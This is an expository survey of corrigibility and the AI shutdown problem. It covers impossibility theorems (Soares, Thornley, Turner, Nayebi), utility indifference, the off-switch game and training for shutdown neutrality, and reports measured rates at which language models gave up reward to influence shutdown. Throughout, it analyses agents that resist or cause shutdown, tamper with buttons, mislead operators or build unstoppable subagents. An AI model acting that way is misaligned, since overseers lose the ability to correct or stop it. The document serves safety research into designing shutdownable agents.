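*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews several unsuccessful attempts to distinguish manipulation from honest counsel. Comparing people's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing will not work, because even true information can change what someone wants. Limiting the AI's impact will not work either, because good advice can have a large impact. Making the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting is hard to reconcile with good teaching, because a teacher has to notice when a student is confused and care whether she understands, and new beliefs often bring new desires.

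The essay suggests that manipulation may have no useful exact definition, because our ordinary notion of it treats a person's free choices as if nothing caused them. Since these attempts at a definition have failed, "the agent does not manipulate its principal" cannot yet serve as an axiom, though their failure does not prove that every attempt must fail.

Carey and Everitt avoid the word by using vigilance, but vigilance depends on the human's true utility function. They concede that a designer who had that function could build a system to maximize it and would have much less need for instructions.

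Shutdown is hard to define once an agent has delegated work. Holtman's factory agent loses points for petrol cars that it builds after a button press. The penalty applies only to cars, so the agent has no incentive to ensure that anyone can stop a subagent it has set up to make only petrol engines. Holtman also imagines the agent subsidizing a hobby club whose members enjoy building engines for its cars. After a button press, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

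**The principal** also varies. Soares and colleagues write about an agent's programmers, and Holtman refers to authorized parties. In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, the user gives the instructions. A company might want its chatbot to keep talking when the user wants it to stop, and the chatbot cannot obey both. The formal definitions above each model a single principal or set of approved channels, so they do not specify whose instruction should prevail.

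The word **"otherwise"** on the lists can be read in two ways. Holtman's agent is supposed to maximize U_N until someone presses the button. In one simulation, it spends the last step before the press upgrading its petrol line, although it knows that the press is coming and that it will never use the upgrade. That is the right decision if "otherwise" means acting as though nobody will ever press the button. If it means maximizing U_N in the time available, the agent should have built ten more cars.

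Cox did not face this difficulty because he could take "and" and "not" from a propositional logic that his readers already shared. Critics who preferred another logic could say exactly which step they rejected. The causal models that Carey and Everitt use come closest to a common language for corrigibility, and their theorems hold whatever events the symbols H and S represent. But a proof that S = 0 follows a request protects nobody if the modeller has left the engine factory out of S, whereas the rules for "and" stay the same whatever the statements are about.

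## Impossibility theorems for agents that accept shutdown

Most definitions of corrigibility forbid an agent from preventing a shutdown command, and several also forbid it from causing one. A series of theorems shows that an agent will break one of these rules if its choices meet certain other conditions, most of which look harmless. The earliest theorems concern the size of a single reward, and later ones don't assume the agent has a utility function.

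### The size of the shutdown reward

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent receives its U_N score if nobody presses the button. If someone presses it, the agent receives a fixed reward, c, for shutting down and less for anything else. Their two theorems show that the agent will give up some reward to prevent a press if c is too low, and to cause one if c is too high.

Suppose that the agent has three possible first actions:

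| First action | Score if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Prevent the press | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Cause the press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

Preventing the press beats the default if 8.1 + 0.1c is greater than 5 + 0.5c, which is true when c is below 7.75. Causing the press beats the default if 0.9 + 0.9c is greater than 5 + 0.5c, which is true when c is above 10.25. Between these values the agent takes the default action.

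The general proof compares a gain with a loss. Preventing the press raises the agent's chance of staying on from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds a 0.4 probability of getting 9 instead of c. But the agent loses one point in the half of cases where nobody would have pressed. It therefore tampers if 0.4 × (9 − c) is greater than 0.5 × 1. Other numbers change the threshold, but a low enough c always makes the gain larger than the loss. The proof for causing a press is the mirror image, with c − 9 in place of 9 − c.

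As tampering becomes cheaper, the range of safe rewards narrows:

| Cost of tampering | Safe values of c |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75 to 10.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 to 10.025 |
| 0.01 | 9.9775 to 10.0025 |
| 0 | 10 only |

When the agent loses nothing by tampering, exactly one reward is safe, so the two theorems give a small uniqueness result within this family of designs. That reward equals the highest U_N score available if nobody presses the button, which is the value Soares and colleagues suggested for their model.

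That value applies to only one situation. Suppose the same agent takes a job where the default action is worth 20 and tampering is worth 19, and the chances of a press are the same. The safe rewards now run from 17.75 to 20.25. No value of c is safe in both jobs, so the theorems rule out a single fixed reward for both. This is why the correction term in utility indifference varies.

A reward for shutdown that is too high can be as dangerous as one that is too low. An agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it. But some conduct that fits the formal description of tampering is innocent. For example, an agent might put extra effort into making a subagent obedient, which might reassure its programmers and make them less likely to press the button.

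### A bonus for obeying

We could try to avoid the balancing act by rewarding obedience directly. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examined a robot that chooses both how to do its task and whether to shut down. They wanted it never to block a shutdown its human had commanded and never to shut down without a command. They also wanted its preferences about shutdown to be independent of its preferences about the task, just as an emergency stop works the same way whatever the machine is doing.

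The independence condition makes the robot's score the sum of a shutdown score and a task score. When two options have equal task scores, the robot must give "off" a higher shutdown score than "on" to obey a shutdown command, and a lower one to stay on when there is no command. Benavoli and colleagues proved that the robot can meet both requirements for all tasks only if the shutdown score depends on the command.

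Designers could give the robot a bonus for doing as it is told. If task scores run from 0 to 10, the bonus must exceed 10, or a high enough task score could outweigh it. With three such tasks at stake, it must exceed 30, and no finite bonus is large enough for every possible number of tasks. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 7, so the robot would get the same total for good work as for bad.

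Benavoli and colleagues instead rank options by obedience first and use the task score only to break ties. This gives up the Archimedean property, which in this setting means that enough task success would outweigh an act of disobedience. Their model takes the human's command as given, so it does not cover a robot that persuades the human not to give one.

### Thornley's First Theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that do not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. The first concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions affect only the probability of a press. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once.

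The theorem has six conditions. They refer to trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and to lotteries over them.

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses this to evaluate its present actions.
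- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it left the button alone, tried to prevent a press or tried to cause one. It may still care whether the press happens.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
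- **Transitivity:** the same condition as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers staying on to shutting down will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to get it pressed.

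To see why, suppose again that the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. Staying on after tampering is a slightly different trajectory from staying on without it, but the two indifference conditions make such differences irrelevant to the agent, and Transitivity lets us carry a preference from one trajectory over to the other. By Backward Induction, the agent then treats the three actions as giving it a 50, 90 and 10 per cent chance of staying on, respectively. Better Chances therefore implies that the agent prefers trying to prevent a press if it would rather stay on, and trying to cause one if it would rather shut down.

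The theorem does not assume completeness, so it also applies to agents with preferential gaps between other options. But it does not cover an agent that has no preference between staying on and shutting down. Such an agent has no reason to tamper, but the theorem's conditions do not rule out its tampering at random.

### When someone asks the agent to stop

Thorstad argues that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thorstad adds a step to Thornley's model in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request can change the agent's choice in two ways.

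A shutdown request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent values continuing at 100 if all goes well and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, and values shutdown at 0. If it thinks a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance, continuing has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. If an urgent request raises that chance to 20 per cent, the expected value falls to 80 − 200 = −120, and the agent now prefers shutdown. All six of Thornley's conditions can still hold. The theorem then implies that the agent will try to cause the shutdown button to be pressed, which Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem allows and Thornley's forbids.

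This depends on the agent giving catastrophes a low score. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that drugs people to maximize their internal satisfaction. It would gladly learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off. A protest gives it no reason to stop, because nothing it learns from the protest makes drugging people score badly.

Thorstad also argues that an agent may care about disobedience itself. If it respects human preferences, it will distinguish between complying with a request and tampering with the button after hearing one, even if everything afterwards is the same. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

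Thornley concluded that designers could not rely on training an agent to dislike tampering. One reason was that the dislike might be too narrow. If designers penalized an agent until it stopped physically blocking the shutdown button, it could still hide its behaviour, mislead or threaten its operators, enlist other agents, or build a decoy button. If they trained against each of these methods, the agent might learn to avoid only those methods. Thornley argued that nobody understood AI systems well enough to distinguish that outcome from a general aversion to tampering.

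He also doubts that the aversion will be strong enough. One that outweighs every temptation in training may be too weak when the agent later finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

Thorstad replies that designers need to instil this special aversion only if the agent is already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. Thornley had argued that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. That falls far short of showing that an agent would be so indifferent to people that it would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thorstad also points out that AI systems apply what they learn to new cases. In his example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

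Some evidence suggests that this has limits. In Jeremy Schlatter's shutdown tests, researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which models should normally give more authority. Benavoli and colleagues note that most of the models then became more likely to resist shutdown. The tests involved only maths problems, so they provide little evidence about catastrophes, but they show that whether a model respects a request can depend on where the request appears.

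Thorstad's objection succeeds against the claim that useful agents will generally resist shutdown, because that claim needs evidence about what agents care about. The objection is weaker against Thornley's advice to designers, because a designer who has to guarantee that an agent will not tamper needs to know that a condition fails in every important case. A plausible explanation of why it might fail is not enough.

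### Thirty-six pairs of trajectories

Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often prefer one state of the button to the other. If they rarely did, the First Theorem would matter little. The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If an agent meeting these conditions has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and anything it likes less than one it also likes less than the other.

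The proof starts from Completeness, which implies that an agent with no preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them. By Transitivity, the agent must then prefer any improved version of either option to the other, and must prefer the other to any worsened version.

Thornley applies this to an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover zero to five facts in either a short trajectory, which ends in early shutdown, or a long one. For a given length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one.

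Suppose the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short trajectory and four in a long one. It must then prefer five facts in a long trajectory to three in a short one, and three in a short one to three in a long one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between a given trajectory and at most one trajectory of the other length. This means it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30. The First Theorem implies that the agent will tamper with the button whenever doing so shifts probability between the two trajectories in one of those pairs.

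The more outcomes an agent distinguishes, the smaller the share of different-length trajectory pairs for which it can lack a preference. If it can discover anywhere from zero to 100 facts, there are 10,201 such pairs, and it can lack a preference for at most 101 of them, about 1 per cent. Thornley acknowledges that a useful agent need not rank trajectories so neatly, but it must usually prefer more success to less in trajectories of the same length, and this is enough to give it many preferences between trajectories of different lengths.

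Without Completeness, the limit of six no longer holds. An agent could have a preferential gap between every short trajectory and every long one, and still prefer more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length.

### What a patient agent will pay

The First Theorem assumes that tampering takes no time or resources. In practice, it takes some of both, which the agent could spend on its work. The Third Theorem shows that hoping this will deter agents from tampering conflicts with wanting them to plan ahead.

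It again assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and also that a number can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. A condition called Pareto Indifference requires the agent to be indifferent between two trajectories if these numbers are the same at every step and any shutdown comes at the same time. Finally, the agent must have some **patience**, meaning that it will sometimes accept less now to get more later, and sometimes refuse more now because it would mean less later.

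Suppose a fact-finding agent normally discovers 10 facts today and 10 tomorrow. It is patient enough to prefer 5 today and 16 tomorrow to this schedule, and to prefer the schedule to 15 today and 4 tomorrow. Now compare the normal schedule with 10 facts today followed by shutdown. By Completeness, there are three possibilities:

- If the agent prefers the normal schedule, it also prefers 5 facts today and 16 tomorrow to 10 today and then shutdown. It would give up five facts today to avoid the shutdown.
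- If it prefers shutdown, it also prefers 10 facts today and then shutdown to 15 today and 4 tomorrow. It would pass up five extra facts today to get the shutdown.
- If it is indifferent, both results follow.

More patient agents will give up more now for the same later gain. To gain six facts tomorrow, an agent that demands two later facts for each one it gives up now will sacrifice three, while an agent that demands only 1.2 will sacrifice five. In Thornley's example, an agent prefers 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, which seems a modest standard for a useful planner. If it also sees no value in a step with no discoveries, it will give up all 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101.

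The theorem compares trajectories and does not prove that an agent will ever get the chance to make such a trade. If tampering meant giving up 60 facts to save 101, an agent willing to give up at most 50 would leave the button alone. Thornley regards impatient agents as a promising option for this reason, but their designers would have to ensure that tampering always required a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept. An agent with no patience at all would ignore everything beyond its next action, and Thornley expects it would be almost useless.

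The result is also relevant to Thornley's doubt about the strength of a trained aversion to tampering. If an agent dislikes tampering as much as losing 40 facts, it weighs that aversion like any other disadvantage, and it will still tamper if it is willing to give up 50 facts to do so.

### Scores for where the agent ends up

In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) asked whether an agent could accept every correction its principal might make, including shutdown and changes to its behavior. ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.) His example is like a building with three rooms, A, B and C. The agent moves around for ten steps and then receives a score that depends only on the room it is in. At the start, it can disable the correction mechanism. If it does not, its principal gives it a new policy that takes it to room A.

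An agent that disables the mechanism can go to whichever room has the highest score, while an agent that accepts the correction gets the score for A. Accepting is therefore never better, and it is equally good only if no room scores higher than A. If the three scores are all different, A has the highest score in one third of the ways to assign them to rooms. This fraction shrinks as the number of rooms grows.

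Now suppose the principal might send the agent to any of the three rooms. For the agent to accept every such correction without loss, each room must score at least as high as the others, so all three scores must be equal. Every policy is then as good as any other.

The score could also depend on whether the agent had accepted correction. If every room scored higher after a correction than any room without one, the agent would never disable the mechanism. But in a building where the principal did not plan to correct the agent, it would have a reason to persuade them to, if it could. Because the scores stay the same when the building changes, a bonus that prevents resistance in one building encourages manipulation in another. Soares and colleagues found the same conflict between their second and third desiderata.

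A commenter on Turner's post illustrated the difficulty with an agent in a hallway that should walk right when a switch is at R and left when it is at L. If someone flips the switch back and forth, the agent passes the same spot repeatedly. No fixed score for positions can produce this behaviour, because the agent would have to rank the right end above the left and the left above the right. We could make the score also depend on the switch, but the agent might then have a reason to control the switch.

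Turner said he had shown the result only for this environment. Another commenter objected that the proof fails if the score can depend on the whole trajectory, because a designer could then subtract points for disabling the mechanism. Turner accepted that such a score mostly works in this example, but thought it merely ruled out the bad action by hand. An agent with that score also violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so Thornley's doubts about general and strong aversions apply if it has to learn the score from training. Turner later judged his post correct in its narrow technical claims but irrelevant to alignment in practice, because rewards in training adjust an AI system's behaviour and need not become its goals.

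Thorstad describes a similar counting argument that Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár made about trained agents in 2023. They considered an agent in an unfamiliar situation where one action shuts it down. For any reward function that favours this action, they swapped the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, the swapped function favours staying on. With many such states, only a small minority of functions favour shutdown. The argument assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any function that fits its training. Thorstad rejects this assumption because models generalize from what they have seen, as with the snakes.

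### A single stream of reward

Aran Nayebi's no-go proposition, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, covers agents that maximize the total of a single stream of reward, with later rewards counting for less. The agent may be uncertain about the state of its environment, which has three special features:

- An "off" action leads to a permanent state with zero reward.
- A "rewire" action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
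- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 desiderata across the whole class of such environments.

Suppose the largest genuine reward is 1 per step and each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Without rewiring, the agent can collect at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. If it rewires its reward to 3 per step, it collects 30, so it will always rewire if it can. Switching itself off gives it zero, so it will refuse whenever it expects a positive total from continuing.

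The proof adds a case in which a reward of half the rewired amount, here 1.5, lies beyond a catastrophic state. Because this reward exceeds every genuine one, the agent will go through the catastrophe to reach it. This step holds only where the agent cannot rewire, since rewiring yields 3 per step, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Nayebi also extends the result to environments where what happens next can depend on the entire history, because the argument uses only the rewards that follow "off" and "rewire".

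Much of the conflict comes from different assumptions. Soares and colleagues let the designer choose the reward for shutdown, and in their simple model one value removes both incentives. Nayebi fixes that reward at zero. He also assumes that the agent cares about the numbers it will receive after rewiring, whereas the usual argument that agents protect their goals assumes that it does not. The earlier delivery agent, for example, would see no benefit in a counter that showed three times as many parcels. Nayebi's result therefore applies to agents that pursue the reward signal itself, not to all agents that maximize expected utility.

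### Choosing which condition to reject

Thornley presents his theorems as a guide for designers. To be sure that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button, designers must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. He proposes two tests for each condition: whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent under control. In 2024 he found no condition that clearly passed both tests.

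| Condition | Theorems that use it | Thornley's view of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | All three | Some promise, but known designs have faults |
| Transitivity | All three | Perhaps feasible, with no clear benefit |
| Completeness | Second and Third | Worth exploring |
| Backward Induction | First | The agent would hardly be useful |
| Better Chances | First | The agent would not act sensibly under uncertainty |
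| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | Perhaps feasible, with no clear benefit |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | At most part of a solution |
| Patience | Third | Promising, but makes the agent less useful |
| Pareto Indifference | Third | Not assessed separately |

The last column contains judgements about training and usefulness, none of which follows from the theorems. If nine conditions together lead to an unacceptable result, we must reject at least one, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

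For the same reason, an impossibility theorem cannot single out a formalism. It can show that nothing satisfies a proposed list of axioms, so there is no point in trying to prove uniqueness for that list. Once we remove a condition, the remaining ones may fit many designs or still fit none. The kind of agent we get also depends on which condition we remove. Without Completeness, an agent can decline to rank short trajectories against long ones. An agent that instead violates Option Set Independence can rank every pair, but may change its ranking when another option becomes available. To derive one of these agents from axioms, we would need a separate reason to keep the condition that the other rejects.

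A design can also avoid one theorem and remain subject to another. The robot that ranks obedience above its task never blocks a command, so it solves the problem that Benavoli and colleagues set. In Thornley's model, however, the robot can influence whether the command comes. Suppose that shutting down would leave its task unfinished. The robot can obey perfectly whether or not anyone presses the button, so its preference between the two outcomes depends on its task score, and it prefers to stay on. If it also meets the six conditions, the First Theorem implies that it will try to prevent the press.

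## Agent designs that each give up a different condition

Because of the impossibility theorems, designers have to give up a condition, and they have chosen different ones. Each design that works, even in a small model, proves that the conditions it keeps are consistent. If two designs meet the same conditions but behave differently, those conditions cannot support a uniqueness theorem. Perez (2026), a legal scholar, credits engineers in *The Law of Stop* with real progress on shutdown resistance but finds that they have not reached a robust solution.

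### Utility indifference

No fixed reward for shutdown is safe in two jobs with very different prospects. Stuart Armstrong's remedy, which Soares and colleagues adapted to their model, is to let the reward vary. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S plus a correcting term f if someone does. We choose f so that, whatever first action a₁ the agent takes, it expects the same total in both cases:

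E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁)

Rearranging gives the correcting term:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first part gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, so it has nothing to gain by preventing one. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from U_S, which removes any gain from causing a press.

Suppose an agent's default action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and tampering with the button is worth 9. If U_S awards 3 points for shutting down, f is 7 after the default action and 6 after tampering. The default action is then worth 10 and tampering 9, whether or not the button is pressed. The agent leaves the button alone as long as tampering is worth less than 10.

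The value of f is fixed once the agent has taken its first action. It adds the same amount to every final action, so it cannot change which of them is best. After a press, the agent therefore takes the best action under U_S, which is to shut down. This means the definition is not circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press and the agent makes that choice using a total that includes f.

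This design gives up Option Set Independence. An agent that expects to deliver 10 parcels values shutdown at 10, so it prefers shutdown to a guaranteed 8 parcels. If its best route closes and it now expects to deliver only 5, it prefers the 8 parcels to shutdown. Its ranking of these two outcomes has changed because another option disappeared.

Soares and colleagues prove that the total expected value of any first action is E[U_N | no press; a₁]. The agent therefore chooses that action as a maximizer of U_N would if it were certain that nobody would press the button, which causes two defects.

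The agent will not pay anything to keep its successors obedient. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and a working stop command would cost it one point of U_N:

| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correcting term | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the stop command | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the stop command | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

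The correcting term cancels the whole penalty for machinery that nobody can stop, so the agent writes the disobedient software. By Theorem 6 in *Corrigibility*, this happens however small the gain and however large the penalty. The defect reflects the tension between Desiderata 4 and 5, because a strict maximizer of U_N would also write the software for the gain.

The agent also has an incentive to arrange for its own shutdown after bad news. In an example from the same paper, the agent watches a coin toss worth 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so watching has an expected value of 5. The agent can also build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. More dangerously, an agent that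 cannot reach its button could commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button.

Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix this second defect. The agent would consider what would happen if the button had no effect, in which case the outcome is worth 5 points with or without the arm. They thought the problem of disobedient successors was harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

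Holtman developed a variant that scores every step. In his simulated car factory, people are due to press the button after six steps, but the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare effort to lobby for an earlier or later press. Each petrol car built before the press earns 2 points. The agent lobbied for a later press when each electric car built after it earned 1 point, for an earlier press at 2.5 points, and not at all at exactly 2 points. A designer would have to find that balancing figure before starting the agent, and if people chose it at the time of the press, the agent could lobby over the figure too. Holtman's agent therefore calculates the balancing amount itself.

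Holtman proves that his design meets the five original desiderata, and a sixth of his own, in a large class of "non-hostile" universes. The agent has an incentive to protect the parts of its design that make it corrigible, but in a hostile universe other forces may be strong enough to break them. The proof also covers only the shutdown behaviour that the designer has scored.

### Uncertainty about the goal

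Under utility indifference, the agent treats a press of the shutdown button as uninformative about what it should be doing. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, drops the assumption that the agent knows its goal. Their robot tries to do what a human values but is unsure what that is, so the human's decision to switch it off is evidence about those values.

Suppose the robot is considering an action that it thinks is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also propose the action and let her decide. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs at rate e, deferring is worth

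0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 6 − 8e.

The robot defers if this is more than 4, which requires e to be below 0.25.

The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the less often she can err before it stops deferring to her. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.9, it defers only if she errs less than about 5 per cent of the time. At 0.99, the limit is about half a per cent. A robot that has learned a lot about what people want therefore has little reason to accept correction from anyone who sometimes makes mistakes.

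The robot may also overestimate how often the human makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with a preferential gap between two options, who might choose one today and the other tomorrow. If the robot learns from data in which she always had to pick one, her reversals look like errors. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot's model of her has to allow incomplete preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes a result of Garber and colleagues that giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait when each sees things the other cannot.

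Like the agent in Thorstad's catastrophe example, a goal-uncertain robot may try to cause a button press after a warning, which conflicts with Desideratum 3.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raised the more serious objection that the robot may be wrong about the range of things people could value. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game.) In one example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both figures are higher than the 1 it would get for the safe action and the 0 it would get for shutting down, so nothing the human says can persuade the faulty robot to choose the safe action, and it ignores a shutdown command too.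 The robot is faulty and the risky action harmful in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 points. The other cases cannot make up for this, because none is worth more than 2.

Carey then tried several repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But a faulty robot will bypass the point where the command takes effect if it can. A large bonus for shutting down removes the incentive to bypass it, but working robots then shut down too, so nobody gains anything.

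A simple form of utility indifference gives the robot, once it reaches the button, whatever utility it would have gotten by continuing. Trivial details then determine whether it accepts shutdown. It accepts if the detour would slightly lower its utility, but takes the detour if it can gain a little, perhaps by putting the button's parts to another use.

Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should depend on weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works. His argument is strong because people need a shutdown button most when the rest of the design has gone wrong. In *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth also disputes the off-switch result.

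### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's proposal gives up Completeness. The agent has preferences between trajectories that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between trajectories of different lengths. It would rather deliver 10 parcels than 8 before a shutdown at noon, but has a preferential gap between either of these and delivering 20 parcels before a shutdown at six.

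Under the proposal's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. An agent with no preference about how long it runs should therefore pick a length at random when it can choose, then do the best work it can in that time.

Usually an agent can only change the chances of an early or late shutdown. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, his rule implies Neutrality, which means roughly that the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between lengths. Consider an AI system that is preparing a legal brief and can write a script to keep itself running:

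| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.50 |

A system that maximizes its expected score writes the script. A neutral system compares the scores for each shutdown time separately. It does nothing, because writing the script scores 1 instead of 3 for one shutdown time and 7 instead of 9 for the other.

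*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward function for training such agents. The agent repeats the same task many times, choosing a short or long trajectory each time. Its reward is its score divided by the best possible score for the length it chose, multiplied by a discount that grows each time it repeats a length. Suppose the discount is 10 per cent per repetition and the agent has chosen the short trajectory three times and never the long one. Ignoring a scaling factor common to both options, it can now receive at most 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for choosing the short one again, or 1 for switching. Over a long series, it does best by choosing each length about equally often.

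Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied this method to neural networks that collect coins in small grids and to language models. In October 2026 they found that the order of the answer options had partly caused their language-model results, so they reran the tests with four models and shuffled options. According to the updated paper, the models learned to vary when they were shut down while almost always choosing the better work for that time. On a scale where 1 means choosing two shutdown times equally often, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after conventional training.

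The harder test used choices like the legal brief, which had not appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of answers that gave something up to influence shutdown. In the low-gain test, doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, conventional training | Main test, new method | Low-gain test, conventional training | Low-gain test, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
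| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98 | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86 | 66 | 76 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 75 | 93 | 71 |

The method moved every model in the right direction, and added randomness does not seem to explain the change. Random answering would pull the figures towards 50 per cent, but Qwen3-14B fell below that on the low-gain test. Still, a model that gives something up to delay shutdown two-thirds of the time is far from neutral. These experiments are evidence that training can weaken preferences about shutdown, but not that it can remove them.

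Thorstad argues that even if the training succeeded, the agent would lose too much usefulness. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and collect 100 coins. An agent trained to ignore length chooses each option half the time and collects an average of 50.5 coins. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the researchers compare its coins with the most it could have collected in the time it chose. Thorstad likens this to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. The man ignores how his choice affects whether he goes to jail, just as the agent ignores how its choice affects the time it has to work.

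Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They expect neutral agents to be useful in deployment, where an agent usually cannot choose its running time, but have not yet tested this. Thorstad's objection is strongest where the agent can choose its running time. Even in the legal example, though, neutrality loses 0.4 points, and the loss would grow if late shutdown allowed much better work.

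Neutrality, as *Towards shutdownable agents* defines it, also seems to share a defect with utility indifference. In the coin toss example, suppose that people press the button 10 per cent of the time anyway, and that a press leaves the agent with a score of zero. Building the arm doesn't change the agent's score in the short trajectories, but in the long ones it replaces an even chance of 10 or 0 with a certain 10. A neutral agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so is better for one trajectory length and no worse for the other. The trained language models behaved similarly in a control test. When an action made early shutdown more likely but improved their scores for given shutdown times, they took it in 92 to 98 per cent of answers.

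The rule does not guarantee obedient successors either. In reply to a reader, one of the authors conceded that the agent would create subagents if doing so looked good enough for every possible length. He expected most of them to be copies of the original, and therefore also neutral, and said the agent would not give anything up to hide them.

### Obedience ranked above the task

Other designs keep complete preferences but put safety ahead of work. Aran Nayebi's agent, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, has five separate scores, which he calls utility heads:

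1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for the human's approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Reversibility:** a penalty for changing how well various other goals could be achieved.
5. **Task:** the ordinary score for useful work, which has an upper and a lower limit.

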